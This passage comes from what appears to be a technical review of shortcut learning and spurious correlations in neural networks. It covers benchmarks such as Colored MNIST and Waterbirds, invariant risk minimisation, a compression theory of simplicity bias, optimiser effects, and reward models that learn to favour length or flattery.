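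Müller and Berens found that the methods differed in how well they separated task features from shortcut features, and that accuracy scores did not show these differences. Combining this separation with rebalanced data gave the best results, so separating the features helped beyond what rebalancing achieved alone. Both techniques require labels for the shortcut.

Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of misleading shortcuts. This quickly becomes difficult because four shortcuts make 16 combinations and eight make 256. If four independent shortcuts each agree with the label 95% of the time, all four mislead in only one image in 160,000, so the test is practical with artificial composites but hardly with ordinary photographs.

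### Training data without conflicting examples

Most benchmarks include at least a few conflicting training examples, and many methods depend on them. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) tests training without any. It gives medical imaging as a realistic case. Hospitals use different equipment and see different patients, so a hospital's image style can match the diagnosis in every training example.

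Pal and colleagues' method first compresses each image into a list of numbers that should vary independently, such as one for colour and others for shape. It then measures how strongly each number correlates with the label, and adds the most random noise to those with the strongest correlations. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy numbers and give nearly the same output with and without the noise. This discourages it from relying on the numbers most strongly correlated with the label, which Pal and colleagues assume to be the shortcut.

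They compared it with JTT and with the method of Nam and colleagues, which gives more weight to examples that are difficult for a deliberately biased network. The test used the original version of Colored MNIST, in which flipped labels limit a network that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy. The relation between colour and label was reversed at test time.

| Test accuracy (%), by share of training images where colour agrees with the label | 50% | 90% | 100% |
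|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| JTT | 56.3 | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| Nam and colleagues' method | 58.5 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| Pal and colleagues' method | 69.9 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

With 10% conflicting examples, the method of Nam and colleagues was only two points behind. Without any, it scored zero, because it had no conflicting examples to give more weight to. A ranking based on the usual benchmarks would not have shown this difference.

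The new method's success depends heavily on the shortcut predicting the label better than the core feature does. On Colored MNIST, the flipped labels guarantee this whenever colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. If the core feature were the better predictor, the method would add the most noise to the core feature instead. When colour was uninformative, the method scored about four points lower than ordinary training.

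Pal and colleagues' method reached 31.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the training set had no conflicting images, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training and 18.8% for JTT. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of separating a complex background from the rest of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues got 38.4% in a similar test with ordinary training of a pretrained network, so pretraining may matter more here than the choice of method. Pal and colleagues' method also scored 87.3% on Waterbirds, but with pretrained features and the usual training set, which includes conflicting images.

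When the CelebA training set contained no blond men or dark-haired women, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9%. The gain was much smaller on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals not seen in training. The method scored 83.3% and ordinary training 81.6%, a difference smaller than the method's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

### Shortcuts in reward models

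Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. In language-model experiments, Lee and colleagues applied their curriculum to a Llama model with one billion weights, and Yunis found no clear benefit from diversity penalties in small transformers. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how several shortcuts interact in large language models as an open research problem, especially when the shortcuts are unknown.

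Reward models are a practical case where several shortcuts occur together. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model to give responses people prefer. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people chose one over the other. If people often choose longer or more flattering responses, it can learn to reward length or flattery instead of quality.

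Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to reduce reliance on several such features at once. For each pair, their loss is roughly

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - \lambda_1 S\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \rho_j^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. $S$ is close to 1 if the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Similar pairs therefore require a larger difference in reward, which gives more weight to choices that the shortcuts cannot explain. The last term penalises the correlation $\rho_j$ between the reward and each shortcut feature across a batch of responses. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, the first change is slight, and the correlation penalty probably has more effect.

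Ye and colleagues describe part of this method as curriculum learning because the two penalty weights rise from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training and then fall to 0.06. The architecture and the order of the examples stay the same. They also have to name the shortcuts in advance. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates flattery, creativity and helpfulness. Treating helpfulness as a shortcut is risky, because a good reward model should usually prefer helpful responses.

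On RewardBench, the method scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival and 84.7% for ordinary training of the same eight-billion-weight Llama model. On RM-Bench, which uses subtle differences in content and style to test reward models, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. Ye and colleagues note that the rival models on RM-Bench had different training data, so the 0.9-point lead may not be due to the method.

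On the hardest level of RM-Bench, the method scored 46.9%, below both another model's 53.0% and the 50% expected from guessing. Yet its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on the same benchmark. Its reward model may still have relied on a stylistic feature that nobody measured, or on a measured one only in certain kinds of response, which an overall correlation would not reveal.

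## Whether complex features are more causal

Erasing simple features, training in rounds and redesigning activation functions all push a network away from the simplest predictive feature. This helps only if the network then learns to use a better feature, which papers often call causal. A feature is causal if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the correct label. One network is more causal than another if its predictions depend more on causal features and less on non-causal ones. Complexity is not part of either definition, and both causal and non-causal features can be simple or complex.

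| | Causal | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The colour of a digit, when the task is to name the colour | The colour of a digit, when the task is to name the digit |
| Complex | The shape of the bird in Waterbirds | A hundred random watermarks that reveal which source an image came from |

Under this definition, whether a feature is causal also depends on where the labels come from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* discusses this in its closing dialogue. If people label photographs by looking at them, the features they look at are causal. But if an X-ray's label comes from a biopsy, the disease produces both the image and the label. Editing the image would not change the biopsy result, so strictly no feature of the image is causal. At best, a feature's link to the disease stays the same across hospitals.

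### The case for complex features

Teney and colleagues give the best argument for preferring complex features. The more complex a task's true mechanism, the more accidental patterns are simpler than it, and the more likely a network is to learn one of them first. For example, few patterns are simpler than the difference between a zero and a one, but many, such as the colour of the sky, are simpler than the difference between two kinds of bird. On a hard task, the simplest predictive feature is therefore probably spurious, and moving away from it improves the odds of learning the true mechanism.

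*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an extreme example that, in one dimension, amounts to a cause $X_1$, a label $Y = 10^6 X_1$ and an effect $X_2 = 10^6\, e\, Y$, where $e$ differs between environments. Predicting $Y$ requires a weight of a million on the cause or about a millionth on the effect. Training tends to produce small weights, so the model relies on the effect, even though the correct weight on it changes with $e$. The example shows only that this can happen, since inverting the factors of a million would make the cause the easier feature.

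*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) makes a similar argument about infrared images of tissue. It says that the features networks learn first may be causal, but are more likely to be shortcuts because they are so simple and so closely fitted to a few samples. It proposes this as a mechanism and cites earlier work in support.

The argument is a reason to distrust the simplest feature on a hard task, but it can't be used to decide how much complexity to aim for. If many accidental patterns are simpler than the mechanism, removing one leaves all the others. For example, the networks that Yunis trained in rounds went from whole digits to finer and finer curves before the photograph mattered at all. Countless other patterns are more complex than the mechanism, and most of those are accidental too.

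### How much complexity the data can pay for

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more precise account, and it contradicts any general rule that complex features are better. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ examples, in as few bits as possible, to somebody who already has the images. You could send a prediction rule $p$, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. Leaving out the uncertainty that no rule can remove, the expected cost is

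$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $D(p)$ is its excess error, the average number of extra bits per example that its wrong probabilities cost. An ideal compressor picks the rule with the lowest total. Since $N$ multiplies only the second term, small datasets favour short rules and large ones favour accurate rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits of excess error per example. The causal rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and adds 0.1 bits per example. A third rule, which uses complex cues to work out which environment each image came from, takes 10,000 bits to describe but adds no excess error.

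| Total cost in bits (invented example) | Shortcut | Causal rule | Environment cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 600 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 examples | 5,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 examples | 50,100 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The causal rule requires the fewest total bits only between 2,250 and 90,000 examples. The learner uses a simple spurious feature when it has fewer examples and a complex spurious feature when it has more. The range also depends on how good the shortcut is. If the shortcut required less than 0.11 bits per example, the causal rule would never require the fewest total bits.

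In the same example, a method that shortens the description of every rule may help or harm, depending on the number of training examples. If every description became ten times shorter, the causal rule would be preferred between 225 and 9,000 examples. This would help anyone with 1,000 examples and harm anyone with 50,000. Shortening only the causal rule's description is much better. If it fell to 100 bits, the causal rule would be preferred from the first few examples up to 99,000. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can shorten the description of a robust rule in this way, which would fit the strong results of pretrained networks on Waterbirds.

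### Testing the predicted switches

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST in which the label is whether a digit is at least five. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits red, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some versions add a watermark in the last column of pixels, chosen at random from the environment's own set of patterns.

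In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so the shortcut, colour, gave the right answer 75% of the time by itself, while the digit was always right. In the other experiment, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The digit was right 85% of the time because some labels were flipped. But a network that had memorised all 100 watermarks could tell which environment an image came from, and then use the colour to predict the label without error. That rule is an exclusive or of colour and environment, the same kind of function that LaBonte and Muthukumar used as their core feature. Here it is spurious, because it would fail in a third environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

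An ideal rule based on colour uses about 0.81 bits per example in the first experiment, and one based on the digit uses about 0.61 in the second. Over enough examples, saving these bits makes up for a longer description.

Marty and colleagues measured a feature's description length by how slowly a network learns it. They trained networks on increasingly large datasets in which only that feature was informative, and added up how much worse each network did on new examples than the final one. For example, if the loss is one bit per example for the first 1,000 examples, which is chance level, and 0.1 bits per example after that, the description length is about 900 bits. They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on the full data, and recorded the dataset size at which scrambling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than scrambling the other.

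The predicted and observed switching points were close, with a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. Noisier colours made networks switch to the digit sooner, and larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch away from it. In the second experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training set sizes and then fell as the set grew. However, the switches were gradual, while the theory predicts sudden ones.

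These experiments are good evidence that more data can move a network from a causal feature to a complex spurious one. They are weaker evidence that networks literally compress, because the predictions came from the learning curves of similar networks. The experiments show that how quickly networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they rely on when both are available. The networks were also small and trained from scratch, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features.

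*Causal Regularization* (2019) argues in the opposite direction from Teney and colleagues. It recommends penalising complexity more heavily than is best for prediction when the goal is a causal model. The paper derives this recommendation under assumptions it calls oversimplified, and offers it as a starting point for discussion.

### An optimiser that learns features more evenly

Simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The standard one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared it with Muon, which developers have adopted for large models such as DeepSeek-V4 because it trains faster. Muon splits the gradient for each weight matrix into simple parts and gives all of them the same size:

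$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns one pattern at a time, starting with the strongest. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weak ones first.

To compare how SGD and Muon handle shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues added one lit pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without it. On images where the pixel pointed to a different digit, the network trained with SGD ended up following the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. Muon learns some of both features in either case, whereas SGD starts with the stronger one, which helps if that is the digit and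 hurts if it is the pixel.

A single pixel is about as simple a function of the image as possible, yet networks trained with SGD relied on the digit when the pixel was faint. Whether a feature is "simple" for a network therefore depends on the strength of its signal as well as the shape of the function, as in the theory of Deng and colleagues.

Dragutinović and colleagues also ran experiments with no shortcut, in which the simpler solution, a shared rule, was the right one. They trained a small transformer to continue sequences that move round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and tested it on steps of −2. With SGD it did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, but with Muon, which has less simplicity bias, it did poorly, apparently because it had learned the steps more separately.

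Chang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with much larger image models, finding that performance tends to be higher when the strength of the bias suits the task. Users can't determine the right strength in advance from these experiments.

### What training data alone cannot settle

When two features predict the label equally well, as actions and places do in BAR, the training data don't determine which one the task is about. Suppose every training image of a bird has a blue sky behind it, and no other image contains a blue sky. A network that relies on the bird fails if the task was to detect blue skies. Making the learning algorithm prefer simpler or more complex features only changes which of the two tasks the network fails.

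More examples of the same kind don't help. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, prove a version of this for systems that learn from rewards. Let a hidden factor influence both $X$ and $Y$, while $X$ has no effect on $Y$. The two are still correlated, and an agent whose reward depends only on their values has no signal that rules out $X$ as a cause. Setting $X$ from outside would settle it, because then

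$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y),$$

where $do$ means that somebody fixed the value of $X$ rather than merely observing it. Chang and Geng's concern is language models that reach correct answers by faulty causal reasoning, which a reward for correct answers then reinforces.

Three kinds of extra information can break the tie.

- Interventions. Somebody replaces the sky behind a bird and asks an annotator for the label again. This applies the definition directly, but requires an edit that changes nothing else.
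- Conflicting examples. A single bird on a grey background, labelled "bird", is enough in principle to rule out the sky. In practice a network can memorise a few such images, and a wrong label would point it the wrong way.
- Several environments. If the sky goes with the label 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, while the bird's shape is equally reliable in both, the sky is suspect. Nobody has to name it beforehand. This fails if the spurious correlation is equally strong everywhere.

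Validation images chosen to favour one feature also provide this information. Tests of the feature sieve and of learned activation functions used such images.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses data from several environments. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In the paper's simplest example, a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, a label $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and an effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another.

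| Best linear weights | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Using the cause alone | 1 | 1 |
| Using the effect alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Using both: cause, effect | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 |

Only the rule that uses the cause alone keeps the same weight, so it is the invariant rule. But it is much less accurate in training. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, its average squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both cause and effect. The invariant rule does better only if something later disturbs $X_2$, in which case the other rule's error can grow without limit. Complexity doesn't affect the choice here, because the cause and effect are equally simple.

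For neural networks, the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $R^e$ of each environment $e$:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in some environment, the network isn't optimal there and is penalized.

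On the original Colored MNIST, whose two training environments differ in how often colour agrees with the label, ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. IRM scored 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test data, not far below the greyscale network's test score of 73.0%. IRM's training used information about which environment each image came from, but did not identify colour as the problem.

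That success has been hard to repeat. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), describe a large 2020 comparison on image datasets by two of IRM's inventors, which found no method that systematically beat ordinary training on new domains. Other researchers identified important cases where IRM fails in theory. The original paper's guarantee covers only linear models and requires more environments as the number of inputs grows.

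Even on Colored MNIST, the advantage can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a version in which the digit is a more reliable guide. With 500 training images, ordinary training scored 69.0%, IRM 72.0% and a greyscale network 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. Quadrupling the data raised accuracy far more than switching to IRM did, as one would expect below the first switching point in Marty and colleagues' theory. The paper also argues that methods of this kind suit spurious signals that are low-dimensional and shift strongly, such as colour, and that subtle, high-dimensional signals are harder to remove. A complex spurious feature may therefore be the worst case for these methods.

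### Whether causal features transfer better

Nastl and Hardt tested the link between causal features and performance in new domains more directly, using tabular data about people instead of images. They chose 16 tasks, such as predicting whether somebody has diabetes, is unemployed or votes, each with a natural division into domains. They then used published research and expert advice to sort the columns by their causal relationship to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", since diabetes treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning an effect of the disease.

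The researchers trained about 42,000 models. On all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate, up to the margin of error, both in the training domain and outside it. On all five tasks with anti-causal columns, adding those columns to the causal ones also improved accuracy outside the training domain. On the eight tasks where the comparison was possible, IRM and four other causal methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns.

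The causal models transferred poorly partly because the causal sets were small, which left the models little information to predict from. In two hospital tasks the sets held 5 of 7,491 columns, and on 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, raise a stronger objection. In the three datasets with the largest gaps, many of the non-causal columns related to the answer in nearly the same way in every domain, while some of the supposedly causal ones shifted the most. They suspect wrong classifications or hidden common causes. To show when causal features do win, they generated data from

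$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

with $x$ as the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ as the non-causal ones and $s = 1$ in training. When $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all features was better, and when it became −1, the model with only $x$ was better.

The formula also shows how large a shift has to be. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with mean zero and $V$ is the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$, the full model adds $(1-s)^2V$ to the unavoidable squared error and the causal model adds $s^2V$. The causal model wins only if $s$ falls below one half, so the unstable relation has to lose more than half its strength. (In this formula $\mathbf{r}$ helps to produce $y$, so it is non-causal in name only. The experiment is really about stable and unstable features.)

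Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory that causal features are best in the worst case, when domains can differ by arbitrarily large interventions, but they doubt that real domains differ that much. They also note that causal relations may not hold equally across domains. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less so in California.

Many image benchmarks may have the same limitation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark cannot test reliance on spurious features if models that are more accurate on familiar data are also reliably more accurate on new data, as they are on most popular benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that this pattern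 can come from averaging over very different test examples, which hides the ones where spurious features do harm.

Better accuracy on new data is poor evidence that a network has learned causal features, because learning a stable non-causal feature also raises accuracy, and learning a causal one may not.

### What would count as evidence

Papers that claim to have made a network rely more on causal features usually support this with heat maps or by showing that the features can be decoded from the network's activations. A heat map centred on an animal shows that this part of the image affected the prediction, but the network may be using the animal's outline, texture or colour. Decoding is weaker evidence still, because it doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

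Randomising a feature shows whether the model uses it, but not whether the correct label depends on it, which the definition also requires. Testing that dependence means changing the feature and determining what the correct label should then be. This is impossible in MNIST-CIFAR because nobody defined a label for a zero paired with a truck. A network that switches from using the digit to using the photograph has learned a more complex feature, but the photograph is not in any sense more causal than the digit.

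In Waterbirds, by contrast, Sagawa and colleagues took each label from the original photograph of the bird. Replacing the bird can change the label but replacing the background doesn't, so a network that relies less on the background is more causal. Ordinary photographs fall somewhere in between. In BAR, for example, the place is meant to be the spurious feature, but an annotator might no longer label a diver's action as diving if the water were edited out.
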